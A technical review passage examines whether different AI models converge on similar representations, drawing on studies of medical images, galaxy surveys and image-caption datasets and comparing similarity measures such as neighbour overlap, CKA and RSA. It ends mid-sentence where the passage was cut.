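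The models showed some sign of convergence with scale. A model's average overlap with the others on chest radiographs correlated with its parameter count (Spearman 0.575) and release year (0.508). But larger models also tend to have wider representations, and when Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues controlled for width, the correlations fell to 0.274 and 0.386 and were no longer significant. With only 18 models, a moderate effect of scale is still possible. Overlap between image models and text models given the radiologists' reports was only 0.013, compared with 0.008 for the untrained image network.

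### The measure matters as much as the images

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues also ranked the same 153 pairs on the same images with other similarity measures. The table gives the lowest and highest correlations with the neighbour-overlap ranking across the five kinds of image.

| Measure | Spearman correlation with neighbour overlap |
| --- | --- |
| linear CKA | 0.705 to 0.855 |
| RSA | 0.402 to 0.871 |
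| RBF CKA (kernel as wide as the median distance) | 0.423 to 0.654 |
| Procrustes distance, reversed | −0.019 to 0.377 |

Switching from neighbour overlap to linear CKA thus reordered the pairs about as much as switching from one kind of medical image to another, and the Procrustes distance gave an almost unrelated order. The Procrustes order may differ partly because the representations were not centred first, so a constant offset between two models counts as a difference in the Procrustes distance but not in CKA.

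### Which radiographs the models agree on

A model pair's score is an average over images, and agreement can be much higher on some images than on others. For each of 2,500 chest radiographs, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues averaged the overlap over all 153 model pairs. They then calculated how much of the variation between radiographs is explained by four sets of properties.

| Property of the radiograph | Share of variance explained alone | Share added to the other three |
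| --- | --- | --- |
| source dataset | 0.483 | 0.138 |
| view (direction of the X-ray beam) | 0.359 | 0.017 |
| patient's sex and age | 0.154 | 0.014 |
| 14 clinical findings | 0.104 | 0.007 |

The source of a radiograph and how the technician took it explained far more than the patient's disease did. The labels matched one radiologist's reading on only 74% of the images checked, so the findings row may understate the role of disease.

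The mix of images probably contributes to the effect of the source, because a small, distinctive group of images can raise neighbour overlap without any agreement on detail. Average overlap was highest, at 0.334, on children's radiographs from a Vietnamese hospital, but the sample contained only 38 of them. Two models that separated these radiographs from the other images, but ordered them at random within the group, would still share on average $10/37$, or 0.27, of each image's ten nearest neighbours. For the 971 radiographs from the largest source, a hospital in Boston, the same calculation gives $10/970$, or about 0.01, and the average overlap was 0.071.

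Familiarity with the images made little difference to average overlap. Overlap was about the same on the Boston radiographs, which three of the 18 models had trained on, as on radiographs from Aachen, which were released after all the models. This is a weak test because most of the models had trained on neither set.

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues also fitted classifiers for the 14 findings on each model's representations and measured their AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive image above a random negative one. A model's AUROC was not significantly correlated with its average overlap with the other models (Spearman −0.185). Three models built for medical images, RAD-DINO, BiomedCLIP and TorchXRayVision, had three of the four highest AUROCs and were among the four models least similar to the rest.

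The models' distances also did not match clinical judgement. For each of 300 sets of three radiographs, a radiologist chose which of two was clinically more similar to the third. The models made the same choice 43% to 51% of the time, no better than chance, while a second radiologist agreed with the first on 73 of 100 sets. The test was hard because the sets were random and, in most of them, the recorded findings did not favour either of the two radiographs being compared with the third.

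### The same model trained twice

The public models differ in too many ways to show why some agree more than others. In their main controlled experiment, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues therefore trained vision transformers on the same 121,135 chest radiographs from the same starting weights (those of DINOv3, a self-supervised model), with five different objectives:

- label supervision: predict 13 clinical findings
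- masked image modelling: fill in hidden parts of the radiograph
- self-distillation: match the output of a slowly updated copy of the network
- image-image contrastive learning: match two altered versions of a radiograph
- image-report contrastive learning: match a radiograph with its written report

They trained each objective three times at each of two model sizes, changing only the random seed, which determines things like the order of the images. They measured the neighbour overlap between runs on 2,500 images from patients outside the training set. They did the same with 16,784 tissue images, leaving out the report objective because those images have no reports. They also repeated three of the objectives on chest radiographs with a different training recipe.

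| Setting | Label supervision | Other objectives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| chest, small model | 0.062 | 0.411 to 0.653 |
| chest, larger model | 0.068 | 0.419 to 0.587 |
| chest, second recipe, small model | 0.100 | 0.668 and 0.802 |
| tissue, small model | 0.273 | 0.450 to 0.603 |
| tissue, larger model | 0.360 | 0.371 to 0.468 |

Label supervision had the lowest average in every setting. For small models on chest radiographs, two supervised runs shared fewer neighbours than the average for two models with different objectives (0.091). Supervised models of different sizes were no more alike, at 0.057, while the other objectives ranged from 0.354 to 0.497.

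The evidence is weakest for the larger model on tissue. Before computing the results, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues decided to conclude that the objective affects agreement only if the gap between the highest and lowest objective averages exceeded the largest spread between pairs of runs with the same objective. The other four settings met this criterion. In this one, the gap was 0.108 but the spread was 0.299, because one masked-modelling run differed from the other two. It overlapped with them by 0.365 and 0.376, while they overlapped with each other by 0.664. With only three runs, one unusual run can easily decide the outcome. Label supervision was also barely below image-image contrastive learning in this setting (0.360 and 0.371), so the large gap on chest radiographs does not appear in every setting.

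Poor training does not explain the low overlap. The small supervised chest models had the second-highest mean AUROC (0.797), behind the image-report models (0.825). The image-image models had the lowest AUROC (0.734) but the second-highest overlap. Agreement was not significantly correlated with accuracy in any of the four groups of controlled models.

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues suggest that predicting 13 findings constrains only the directions in the representation that separate those findings. The network can arrange images with the same findings in many ways, and different runs may arrange them differently. The other objectives constrain each image much more, for example by requiring the network to distinguish it from every other image in a batch. A simulation with small networks fits this account, but they did not test it in the medical models. Image-report models agree well with each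 other even though radiologists also write the reports, which suggests that the problem is the narrowness of the labels, not the use of human knowledge in training.

If this account is right, the result could depend heavily on the measure. Neighbour overlap depends on how a model arranges images within a class, but that arrangement may barely affect linear CKA. The CIFAR-10 classifiers that Kolling and colleagues compared also differed only in their random seed, and their CKA was usually above 0.9. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues tested the effect of the objective only with neighbour overlap and a closely related measure, and they say that CKA and RSA have yet to be tried.

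The shared starting weights are another limitation. They cannot fully explain the effect, because most of the trained models had moved far from them (the overlap between a small chest model and its starting point was between 0.033 and 0.146). But the control runs from random weights had only one seed per objective and gave mixed results, so the size of the effect without a shared start is unknown.

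A further experiment compared the effects of the random seed and the training data. Two image-image models with the same seed but trained on different patients overlapped by 0.780, while two trained on the same patients with different seeds overlapped by 0.594. Both sets of patients came from the same hospital, so this shows only that the choice of patients from one source matters little. A different hospital or kind of image could matter far more.

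### Agreement between runs is not consistency across datasets

These experiments can show that the objective causes a difference in agreement. Ciernik and colleagues could not show this because they used models that other people had trained. Comparing the public medical models could not show it either, because TorchXRayVision, the only one trained on labels, was also the smallest and the only convolutional network.

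However, the controlled experiments do not show which objective gives the most stable similarity ranking. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues say their result extends the finding of Ciernik and colleagues, but their result concerns the level of similarity on one kind of image, not consistency across datasets.

Their models would allow a direct test. The held-out chest radiographs come from six sources, so researchers could rank the model pairs by similarity on each source and correlate the rankings between sources, separately for each objective. Six models per objective (two sizes with three seeds each) would give only 15 pairs, but that is enough for a first look.

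The low overlap between supervised runs raises another problem for rankings. If retraining a model with a new seed replaces most of its neighbours, it may also change which other model it most resembles. A ranking by neighbour overlap might then hold for one set of weights but not for another run of the same training recipe.

### Moving a classifier from one model to another

Two models can give an image different neighbours and still contain the same diagnostic information. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues fitted classifiers on one public model's representations of chest radiographs and applied them to another's. The classifiers can be applied directly only when the representations have the same length, and their average AUROC was then 0.506, almost exactly chance. The researchers then used unlabelled radiographs to fit a linear map from the new model's representations to the old one's. With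 4,096 radiographs, the classifiers kept 98.7% of their original AUROC on average, and with up to 25,000 they slightly exceeded it.

Transfer through the linear map worked better for model pairs with more overlap (Spearman 0.625), but Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues added this analysis after setting their rules. In their planned test, which used another transfer method, the relationship was not significant (0.240).

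### Galaxies seen by different instruments

Astronomers often observe the same galaxy with several instruments and have independent estimates of its physical properties. In *The Platonic Universe*, Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues (2025) used such data to test whether models that capture more physics also have more similar representations. They tested eleven families of models, with between 15 million and 28 billion parameters. Only two were trained mainly on astronomical data.

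Their probe data paired images from Hyper Suprime-Cam (HSC), a ground-based telescope camera, with other observations of the same galaxies: about 102,000 images from the ground-based Legacy Survey, 18,600 spectra, and 1,670 infrared images from the James Webb Space Telescope (JWST). To measure how much physics a model captures, they fitted linear predictors of three properties on 45,000 galaxies: redshift (which indicates distance), stellar mass, and star formation rate relative to that mass. They scored the predictors by $R^2$, the share of variance explained.

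Larger models predicted these properties better, and models that did well on HSC images also did well on JWST images. Neighbour overlap rose with this performance in several comparisons:

- Between neighbouring sizes in the same family, it correlated with the larger model's $R^2$ at 0.679 to 0.724.
- Between a model and all the others, it correlated with $R^2$ at 0.455 when they measured performance on JWST images and 0.432 on HSC images.
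- Between a model's representations of HSC images and a separate model's representations of spectra, it was higher for image models with a higher $R^2$.

Linear CKA showed no clear trend in the first two comparisons and only a borderline one in the third. Borrell and colleagues conclude that better models represent the same galaxies as similar but do not share an overall layout. Huh and colleagues also found a weak CKA trend in their first attempts.

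The evidence that agreement rises with model size is weaker. Neighbour overlap rose with size in 60 of 96 comparisons (62%, $p=0.02$), but the test treats these as independent even though many of them use the same models. For DINOv3, overlap rose in only 9 of 27 comparisons. Its smaller versions were trained to imitate a large one, and the larger of these resembled that teacher more and other families less, although they predicted physics about as well or better. On JWST images, overlap with the teacher rose from 0.278 for the smallest of these versions to 0.405 for the largest, while average overlap with other families fell from 0.230 to 0.160. Borrell and colleagues left DINOv3 out of the performance comparisons above, so those correlations describe only the models that already fitted the expected pattern better.

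### Shared neighbours without a shared predictor

In October 2026, a team that includes some of the same researchers set a stricter test. In *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics*, Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues (2026) compared each model's representation of a galaxy in HSC with its representation of the same galaxy in another survey, using every layer of 36 models. For spectra, they used the fixed representations of a separate model. In all 139 comparisons, neighbour overlap was significantly above chance in at least one layer. To account for the search over layers, they shuffled the galaxies 9,999 times and took the highest score over all layers each time.

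They then used 31 models and HSC and JWST images of 45,000 galaxies to test whether redshift predictions transfer between surveys. For each model, they fitted a linear predictor of redshift on its final representations from one survey and applied it, unchanged, to its representations from the other. Within a survey, the mean $R^2$ was 0.503. Across surveys, $R^2$ was negative for every model, with a median of −1.43, so the predictions were worse than guessing the average redshift. Models with more neighbour overlap did not transfer significantly better.

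Neighbour overlap and CKA ignore rotations of the representation, but a fixed predictor does not, so it can fail even when both scores are high. Suppose a model represents each galaxy by two uncorrelated numbers with the same variance, and the first is the galaxy's redshift minus the mean. In the other survey, the model gives the same two numbers in the opposite order. All distances are unchanged, so neighbour overlap and CKA are both 1. But a predictor that uses the first number as the redshift now uses the wrong one. Its squared error is twice the variance of redshift, so $R^2=1-2=-1$. If the redshift number had instead changed sign, $R^2$ would be −3.

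The direct transfer between medical models failed in a similar way, with an AUROC of 0.506, and a linear map repaired it. Duraphe and colleagues deliberately tested transfer without such a map. They fitted a common space for HSC images and spectra, which helped to match observations of the same galaxy, but did not use it to predict physical properties. Their result rules out swapping one survey's representations directly for another's, but the physical information may still be present, and a simple map might recover it.

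Choosing a layer by similarity also worked badly. Duraphe and colleagues picked the layer whose representations best matched each galaxy to itself in the other survey, and compared it with the layer that best predicted a physical property on validation data. The layer chosen by similarity gave a lower $R^2$ in all eight tests, by 0.060 to 3.62.

### Where the astronomy results disagree

The two studies differ most on the effect of scale. After controlling for representation width, survey and model family, Duraphe and colleagues found no reliable increase in neighbour overlap with parameter count. They searched all layers and kept DINOv3, whereas Borrell and colleagues used one recommended layer per model and found their clearest trend without DINOv3. Either the choice of layers or the treatment of DINOv3 could explain the difference. The medical models also showed no significant effect of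 size after controlling for width, so the evidence that models converge with scale is weak in both domains.

The studies' results also seem to conflict on the role of physical properties. When Borrell and colleagues removed the directions that predict the three physical properties, similarity fell in all 21 model pairs, while removing random directions had no such effect. Duraphe and colleagues removed the part of the representations that brightness, colour and redshift explain linearly, and 97% of the neighbour overlap between surveys remained. These results are compatible if physical properties contribute to the agreement but most of it comes from something else, such as the galaxy's shape or its surroundings in the image.

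In the same set of controls, removing the five directions with the most variance raised neighbour overlap to 128% of its original value but cut CKA to 37%. This fits linear CKA's emphasis on the directions that vary most.

Smith and Sourav (2026), in *Gestalt*, give a more favourable account of convergence. They combined the representations of 22 models into a single representation of 1,024 numbers, without labels, by rescaling each model's representations and keeping the directions on which the models agree most. The combination beat every individual model on 19 of 21 measures of galaxy properties. For redshift from JWST images, its $R^2$ was 0.658, compared with 0.565 for the best single model. Smith and Sourav interpret the models as noisy views of a common structure, which becomes clearer when the views are combined.

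Performance rose as Smith and Sourav added models, and for small groups, one model from each family worked better than a random selection. This suggests that the models still differ in useful ways, either because each makes different errors or because each captures something the others miss. Combining models that had the same representation would add nothing, so the gain does not show that these models are close to convergence.

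### What a ranking from everyday photographs can tell you

None of these studies ranked the same model pairs on both everyday photographs and specialist images. The best direct evidence is still the poor match that Ciernik and colleagues found for their two medical datasets. Surprisingly, given that result, the ranking of the 18 medical models carried over fairly well between tissue, retina, skin and X-ray images. The two studies used different measures, but the choice of models may explain more of the difference. Many of the 18 are closely related, which shows on any kind of image.

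A ranking from photographs should therefore be most useful for identifying models that share a recipe or starting weights. It is a much weaker guide to which unrelated models will agree on radiographs or galaxy images. Choosing a model for specialist work because it resembles the others is also risky, since three of the four most accurate models on chest radiographs were among the four least similar to the others.

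## Does the convergence trend hold beyond one set of web captions?

The platonic representation hypothesis predicts that models become more alike as they become more capable. Huh and colleagues found this trend on one set of scene photographs and one set of captioned Wikipedia images, so it needs testing on other probe datasets.

### Accuracy and similarity on 23 image datasets

Ciernik and colleagues tested whether vision models with similar representations also perform similarly. For each of 64 models and 23 datasets, they trained a linear classifier on the model's representations and measured its accuracy on held-out images, averaged over three random seeds. The *performance gap* between two models is the absolute difference between their accuracies. On each dataset, they correlated this gap with linear CKA across model pairs.

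If similar models perform similarly, the correlation should be negative. How negative it was depended on the dataset:

| Type of dataset | Correlation between similarity and performance gap |
| --- | --- |
| natural, single-domain | strongly negative, except on SVHN (house numbers) |
| structured | strongly negative, but there are only three such datasets |
| natural, multi-domain | varies widely, and is weakest on ImageNet-1k |
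| specialised | weak or absent |

The performance gap between two models is zero whether both are right 60% of the time or both are right 95% of the time, so a small gap does not show that the models are good. The hypothesis is about pairs in which both models are good, so the accurate but dissimilar models on ImageNet-1k count against it. Single-domain datasets such as Flowers have no such pairs, which fits the hypothesis.

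The weak correlations on specialised datasets are harder to interpret because similarity and performance gaps both varied less there, which by itself can lower a correlation. A model that classifies flowers well may also classify tissue slides poorly, so the correlation can change between datasets because the performance gaps change, the similarities change, or both.

Ciernik and colleagues attribute the ImageNet result to contextual cues. ImageNet photographs have varied backgrounds and its 1,000 categories differ in many ways, so networks can use different cues to classify them. One network might recognise a boat by its hull and another by the water around it. Both would be accurate, but their representations could differ. Photographs of flowers offer fewer such cues, because their backgrounds are similar and the network has to use details of the flowers themselves.

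This could also explain why multi-domain datasets vary so much. The cropped images in Pascal VOC 2007 and the tiny ones in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 show little background, and Caltech-101 seems to have plainer backgrounds than ImageNet, so all four might behave more like single-domain datasets. Another possible explanation is that many of the 64 models were trained on ImageNet and may have learned features that work well only there. Masking the backgrounds of ImageNet photographs would help separate the two explanations. If context is the cause, accurate but dissimilar pairs of models should become rarer.

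High similarity can even indicate low capability. *Dogs aren't Cars* attributes the close agreement between its lowest-capacity models to "capacity-forced convergence", in which small networks lack the capacity for distinctive features and so rely on broad categories. Huh and colleagues expected large networks to converge instead. On chest radiographs, a model's accuracy did not correlate significantly with its similarity to the other models.

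### Fifty-five language models on the original captions

The best-known evidence for the hypothesis is that stronger language models agree more with vision models. Koepke and colleagues retested this on the same 1,024 Wikipedia pairs with 55 language models, 19 from the original work and 36 newer ones from families including Qwen3, Gemma 3 and OLMo 3. They compared each language model with four sizes of DINOv2, using neighbour overlap with $k=10$.

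Six benchmarks measured capability. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the sensible continuation of a passage, and Wikitext tests how well it predicts Wikipedia text. MMLU tests general knowledge, LogiQA2 tests logical reasoning, ARC Challenge has science questions, and GSM8K has arithmetic word problems.

For each benchmark, they fitted a straight line to the 19 original models, predicting alignment from the benchmark score. They then used that line to predict the alignment of the newer models and computed

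$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i(a_i-\hat a_i)^2}{\sum_i(a_i-\bar a)^2}$$

where $a_i$ is a newer model's actual alignment, $\hat a_i$ is the line's prediction and $\bar a$ is the average over the newer models. As with the redshift predictions, a negative value means that the line does worse than guessing the average.

Koepke and colleagues also repeated the test separately on 25 newer models that had only initial training on text ("pretrained") and 20 that were trained further, for example to follow instructions or reason ("post-trained"). The table gives averages over the four DINOv2 sizes.

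| Benchmark | Original 19 | Newer 36 | Newer, pretrained | Newer, post-trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HellaSwag | 0.75 | 0.30 | −0.23 | −1.11 |
| Wikitext | 0.73 | 0.49 | −0.27 | −0.48 |
| ARC Challenge | 0.70 | −0.58 | −1.34 | −3.61 |
| MMLU | 0.43 | −0.66 | −1.80 | −4.55 |
| LogiQA2 | 0.43 | −1.41 | −3.16 | −12.54 |
| GSM8K | 0.34 | −1.75 | −5.11 | −11.01 |

The old trend did not extend to the newer models on the four knowledge and reasoning benchmarks. It partly extended to them on HellaSwag and Wikitext, but only for the mixed set of 36. Both benchmarks test something close to what language models learn in their initial training, and HellaSwag no longer separates recent models well.

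Alignment can still be rising with capability when $R^2$ is negative. Suppose the newer models follow a line with exactly the old slope, but 0.03 lower, and their alignment scores have a standard deviation of 0.02. Then $R^2=1-0.03^2/0.02^2=-1.25$, although stronger models are still more aligned. $R^2$ measures how well the old line predicts the new scores, which is a stricter test than whether alignment still rises. It also becomes more negative when the scores are close together, which may be one reason why the separate groups did so badly.

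Smoothed curves are better evidence for a plateau because they don't assume a straight line. Koepke and colleagues fitted such curves to all 55 models using RSA and linear CKA, and the curves flattened over the range of the newer models on every benchmark. With these two measures, $R^2$ for the newer models was also negative on all six benchmarks, including HellaSwag and Wikitext. The RSA result is more informative because the original 19 models had a clear trend under RSA ($R^2$ of 0.60 on HellaSwag and 0.69 on Wikitext) but only a weak one under CKA (0.21 and 0.32).

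The test uses progressively better language models but keeps the vision model fixed, whereas under the hypothesis, both improve. A fixed vision model could limit how far alignment can rise. The plateau appeared with all four sizes of DINOv2, so a small vision model is not the cause, but all four come from one family with one training objective.

The convergence trend had weakened on a million Wikipedia pairs, but it returned when Koepke and colleagues raised $k$ from 10 neighbours to 1% of the pool, roughly the same share as 10 neighbours among 1,024. As the pool grew from 1,024 to a million pairs, agreement on the single nearest neighbour fell about fifty-fold between vision and language models, but by at most half between two models of the same data type.

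There is less evidence for other kinds of data. Koepke and colleagues compared language models with one video model and one audio model, using about 1,000 captioned clips for each. Alignment rose slightly with language-model strength for video and stayed flat for audio. The audio captions were terse, which may have hidden a trend.

### Better captions, stronger trend

Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, argue that poor captions can hide the trend in vision-language alignment too. They compared 21 language models with DINOv3 on three image-caption datasets, again using neighbour overlap with $k=10$ and 1,024 pairs at a time. They took each language model's highest score over all pairs of layers and correlated these scores with MMLU accuracy.

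To separate caption length from quality, they also had a language model shorten the captions in DOCCI, a dataset of photographs with long descriptions. One original caption describes a teddy bear, its hat, bow, paws and eyes, the objects around it, and the light and shadows on the wall. The shortest version keeps the bear, its hat and bow, a paddle, a cube game and a few words about the setting.

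| Dataset | Captions | Correlation with MMLU | p-value | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WIT | short and noisy, from Wikipedia | 0.46 | 0.03 | 0.04 to 0.74 |
| CC3M | short, written by a model | 0.26 | 0.25 | −0.19 to 0.62 |
| DOCCI | long and detailed, written by people | 0.66 | 0.001 | 0.32 to 0.85 |
| DOCCI, shortened | about a tenth of the original length | 0.59 | 0.005 | 0.21 to 0.81 |

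The intervals come from a calculation done separately from the paper, using Fisher's approximation and treating the 21 models as independent. Several models belong to the same family, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

The wide overlap between the intervals for WIT and DOCCI doesn't settle whether the trends differ, because the same 21 models appear in both. If the models' alignment scores on WIT closely track those on DOCCI, even the modest difference between 0.46 and 0.66 can be significant. Williams's test, the usual test for two correlations that share a variable, gives a p-value of about 0.27 if the two sets of alignment scores correlate at 0.5, 0.09 at 0.8, and 0.01 at 0.9. The correlation between the two sets of scores is missing. It is a kind of similarity consistency, since it measures whether the language models' ranking by alignment carries over from one caption dataset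 to the other.

A correlation of 0.66 is about as strong as the original trend. Among the 19 original models, MMLU and alignment on WIT had an $R^2$ of 0.43, or a correlation of about 0.66.

Herbst and colleagues conclude that the trend persists for newer models when captions are clean and informative enough. But their 21 models include both older BLOOMZ models and recent ones, and a correlation over a mixed group can come entirely from the difference between weak and strong models. Suppose there are five weak models and 16 strong ones, and the strong models average 50 points higher on MMLU and 0.10 higher in alignment. Within each group, the two measures are unrelated and have standard deviations of 15 points and 0.03. The overall correlation is then about 0.67, even though alignment doesn't rise with MMLU score among the strong models. These numbers are invented, but the correlation among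 the recent models alone would show whether something similar happened in their study.

The correlation between alignment and accuracy also depends on the benchmark. On DOCCI, alignment correlated at 0.73 with accuracy on ARC Challenge, but not significantly with accuracy on GSM8K. Herbst and colleagues suggest that science and general knowledge questions draw on facts about the world that images also reflect, while arithmetic mostly doesn't. If so, a language model could get much better at mathematics without becoming more similar to a vision model.

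### Are the captions really responsible?

The three datasets in that comparison differ in both images and captions. Only the full and shortened DOCCI captions share the same images, and the correlation changed little between them, from 0.66 to 0.59. Caption length is therefore unlikely to explain the weaker trends on WIT and CC3M. Noise in the captions or differences in the images might explain them. The CC3M result weakens the noise explanation, because its captions and the shortened DOCCI captions are both model-written, yet the correlations were 0.26 and 0.59, respectively.

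A more direct test would keep the Wikipedia images and replace their captions. Koepke and colleagues did this to measure the level of alignment, using Google's Gemini to write new captions of several lengths. Their results suggest that the original captions are indeed poor. Two language models from different families had an RSA score of 0.75 on the original captions, whereas language models had scores of at least 0.92 with each other on the new captions of every length. They tested the newer language models on the original captions, so they could have missed a trend that better captions would reveal.

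But better captions did not close the gap between vision and language models. As the new captions grew longer, RSA between the two kinds of model rose from 0.48 to 0.64, then levelled off at about 250 words. On ImageNet photographs, RSA also levelled off at 100 to 250 words, but it reached only 51% to 58% of the level between two vision models, while linear CKA reached 83% to 92%.

Koepke and colleagues interpret this as agreement on broad categories and disagreement on finer distinctions. To locate the agreement, they compared DINOv2 with an OpenLLaMA model, starting with the main direction of variation in each model's representations and adding one direction at a time. On ImageNet, RSA peaked at 0.75 with three directions and fell to 0.55 with all of them. Two vision models or two language models still agreed when the remaining directions were included, so those directions were not just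 noise.

Herbst and colleagues also reduced the dimensions, but measured alignment by neighbour overlap on WIT. The original language models had 1,536 to 5,120 dimensions. Alignment stayed about the same with around 100, but collapsed under much stronger compression. Agreement on close neighbours therefore seems to need more than a few broad distinctions, though 100 dimensions is a small part of a language model's representation. The two results come from different measures and images, so they do not contradict each other.

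The two accounts are partly compatible, since alignment could rise with capability on good captions and still level off well below the agreement between two vision models. They differ on whether recent language models still become more aligned as they improve. Testing only recent models on Wikipedia images with rewritten captions would address that question directly.

### Shorter captions lower the scores but keep the order

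The shortened DOCCI captions also give a small test of whether a ranking holds when the probe data changes. Herbst and colleagues compared three kinds of pair: a vision model with a separately trained text model, the image and text encoders of a model trained to match images with text, and two models that take the same type of data. Shorter captions lowered the vision-language scores but left the order of the pairs largely unchanged.

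At every caption length, DINOv2 and DINOv3 aligned more closely with two text-embedding models (language models adapted to represent whole passages) than CLIP's image encoder did with its text encoder. This is surprising because neither DINO model was trained on captions. CLIP can read only 77 tokens, so the researchers split longer captions into pieces and averaged the results. Splitting might have put CLIP at a disadvantage on the long captions, but the DINO models also had the higher alignment on the shortest ones.

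Three image-text models also kept their order across datasets with different images:

| Model | WIT | COCO | DOCCI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding | 0.218 | 0.407 | 0.445 |
| CLIP | 0.199 | 0.317 | 0.292 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.079 | 0.285 | 0.258 |

COCO is a collection of everyday photographs with short human-written captions. The scores are neighbour overlaps between the final image and text representations of the same model. CLIP scores close to Qwen3-VL-Embedding on WIT and close to SigLIP 2 on the other two datasets, so the spacing between models changes a lot even though their order doesn't. Three models give only three comparisons, and the groups of pairs in the DOCCI test were already far apart, so we can't infer much from either result about the order of 21 fairly similar language models.

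### What one caption leaves out

Even a good caption describes only part of an image, and another person would describe a different part. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (Kutlu, 2026) treats these differences as measurement noise. A language model that gives very different representations to two captions of the same photograph will score poorly against a vision model, even if its representations, averaged over many captions, match the vision model's well.

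Suppose each image has several captions written independently. The representation of one caption is the average over all the captions that people might write for that image, plus a deviation specific to that caption. Let $B$ be the covariance of the averages across images, and $W$ the typical covariance of the deviations. If the researcher averages the representations of $r$ captions, the deviations shrink and the total covariance is $B+W/r$. The *reliability factor* of the text side is

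$$A(r)=\frac{\lVert B\rVert_F}{\lVert B+W/r\rVert_F}$$

It rises towards 1 as $r$ grows. The image or video side has a factor of its own, and linear CKA splits into three parts:

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{observed}}=\mathrm{CKA}^*\times A_{\text{image}}\times A_{\text{text}}$$

Here $\mathrm{CKA}^*$ is the corrected alignment between the two averages. The split works because the deviations are unrelated to the image, so they increase the denominator of CKA but add nothing to the numerator, which measures what the two sides share.

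Two captions per image are enough to estimate $B$ and $W$. The covariance between the representations of an image's two captions estimates $B$, because their deviations are unrelated to each other. The difference between the two representations estimates $W$.

Kutlu compared 16 language models with the largest DINOv2 model on 3,200 COCO photographs with five captions each and 5,000 MSR-VTT video clips with 20 captions each. The table shows five of the language models. Pythia, Qwen2.5 and BLOOM are families of ordinary language models, and MiniLM is a small model with 22 million parameters, trained to give similar representations to sentences with similar meanings.

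| Language model | COCO: raw CKA | COCO: text reliability | COCO: corrected | MSR-VTT: raw CKA | MSR-VTT: text reliability | MSR-VTT: corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniLM | 0.517 | 0.796 | 0.650 | 0.268 | 0.577 | 0.516 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.438 | 0.669 | 0.655 | 0.196 | 0.399 | 0.548 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.407 | 0.606 | 0.672 | 0.171 | 0.350 | 0.546 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.283 | 0.439 | 0.642 | 0.139 | 0.295 | 0.524 |
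| BLOOM-7B1 | 0.190 | 0.346 | 0.547 | 0.075 | 0.240 | 0.350 |

For Pythia-6.9B on COCO, $0.672\times 0.606=0.407$. (All the vision models see the same photograph, so the image side has a factor of 1. On MSR-VTT, the video side has a factor of about 0.9.)

MiniLM beats every other model in the study on the raw scores because it is less sensitive to wording. After the correction, it falls behind all five Pythia models on both datasets, although only narrowly on COCO. Across all 16 models, the raw and corrected rankings have a Spearman correlation of 0.80 on COCO and 0.86 on MSR-VTT.

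The correction depends on a model of the noise. Kutlu tested this model by using two captions to predict the CKA for an average of more captions. On MSR-VTT, the average errors for 6, 12 and 18 captions were at most 0.004, and the test passed. On COCO, the average errors were 0.009 to 0.014, but the upper ends of their intervals exceeded the limit of 0.03 Kutlu had set in advance, so the test failed. The COCO test made its prediction on one half of the images and checked it on the other, which added sampling error. The corrected COCO scores are therefore less secure than the MSR-VTT scores.

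Neighbour overlap also depends on the number of captions. For Pythia-6.9B, it rose from 0.118 with one COCO caption to 0.211 with the average of five. On MSR-VTT, it rose from 0.038 to 0.154 with 20 captions. Low scores on WIT, which pairs each image with one caption, may therefore reflect the captions as much as the models.

The correction also changes the trend with model size, but the effect differs by family. In the Pythia family, raw alignment fell as the models grew, on both datasets. Almost all of the fall came from lower text reliability. After correction, alignment rose slightly with size on COCO and stayed nearly flat on MSR-VTT. In the BLOOM family on COCO, raw alignment rose with size, but about two thirds of the rise came from higher reliability. In the Qwen2.5 family on COCO, alignment showed almost no trend with size.

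A raw trend can therefore appear or disappear because larger models respond differently to the wording of captions. This might explain some of the disagreement about newer language models, but Kutlu measured size instead of benchmark performance and tested no model with more than about 7 billion parameters. The result also depends on the layer, which Kutlu chose for each language model by its raw score. An earlier layer would have given BLOOM-7B1 a higher corrected alignment.

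### A stable order can come from the captions

The 16 language models rank in a similar order on COCO photographs and MSR-VTT videos. The Spearman correlation between the two datasets, calculated for this report from Kutlu's published scores, is 0.99 for raw alignment and 0.88 for corrected alignment.

The raw ranking is more stable than the corrected one, even though noise distorts it. A language model's sensitivity to wording persists across datasets, so it pushes the same models up or down on both. The correction removes this effect and brings many of the models' scores close together. On COCO, 11 of the 16 models have corrected scores between 0.638 and 0.672, so small changes are enough to reorder them. High similarity consistency therefore doesn't guarantee that a ranking measures agreement about the content of the images.

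All 16 pairs include the same vision model, and 14 of the language models come from three families, so 0.99 is not comparable with the average of 0.756 for pairs of vision models. Both datasets also have short human-written captions. A dataset with long descriptions might change the order more.

Shared captions also complicate the comparison with models of the same data type. Two language models given the same caption process the same wording, which a vision model never receives. On COCO, the median raw CKA between two language models was 0.574 when they were given the same caption and 0.193 when they were given different captions of the same image. Using the same caption for both language models, as Koepke and colleagues and Herbst and colleagues do, therefore raises their similarity relative to that of vision-language pairs.

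When Kutlu used separate captions and corrected for noise, language models still agreed strongly with one another (median 0.865). But the gap between vision-language pairs and pairs of vision models depended on the dataset. On COCO, the largest DINOv2 had a corrected alignment of 0.672 with Pythia-6.9B, almost the same as its 0.679 with the most similar vision model from another family. On MSR-VTT, the equivalent gap was 0.139. Some vision models were much less aligned with DINOv2 than any language model was, with masked autoencoders scoring only about 0.12 on COCO.

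### How much images and text have in common

Averaging over captions removes differences between the people who wrote them, but not the differences between images and language. Ordinary captions won't record the exact position of every leaf on a tree, no matter how many there are, and an image can't show what a person in it did yesterday.

*Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment* (Tjandrasuwita et al., 2025) examines alignment between separately trained models. According to Koepke and colleagues, it found that alignment depends on how similar the two kinds of data are and on the balance between the information they share and the information that only one contains.

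A simple example shows why this balance matters. Suppose an image model represents 100 independent features with equal variance, and a language model represents 80. Sixty features are the same in both. Linear CKA is then

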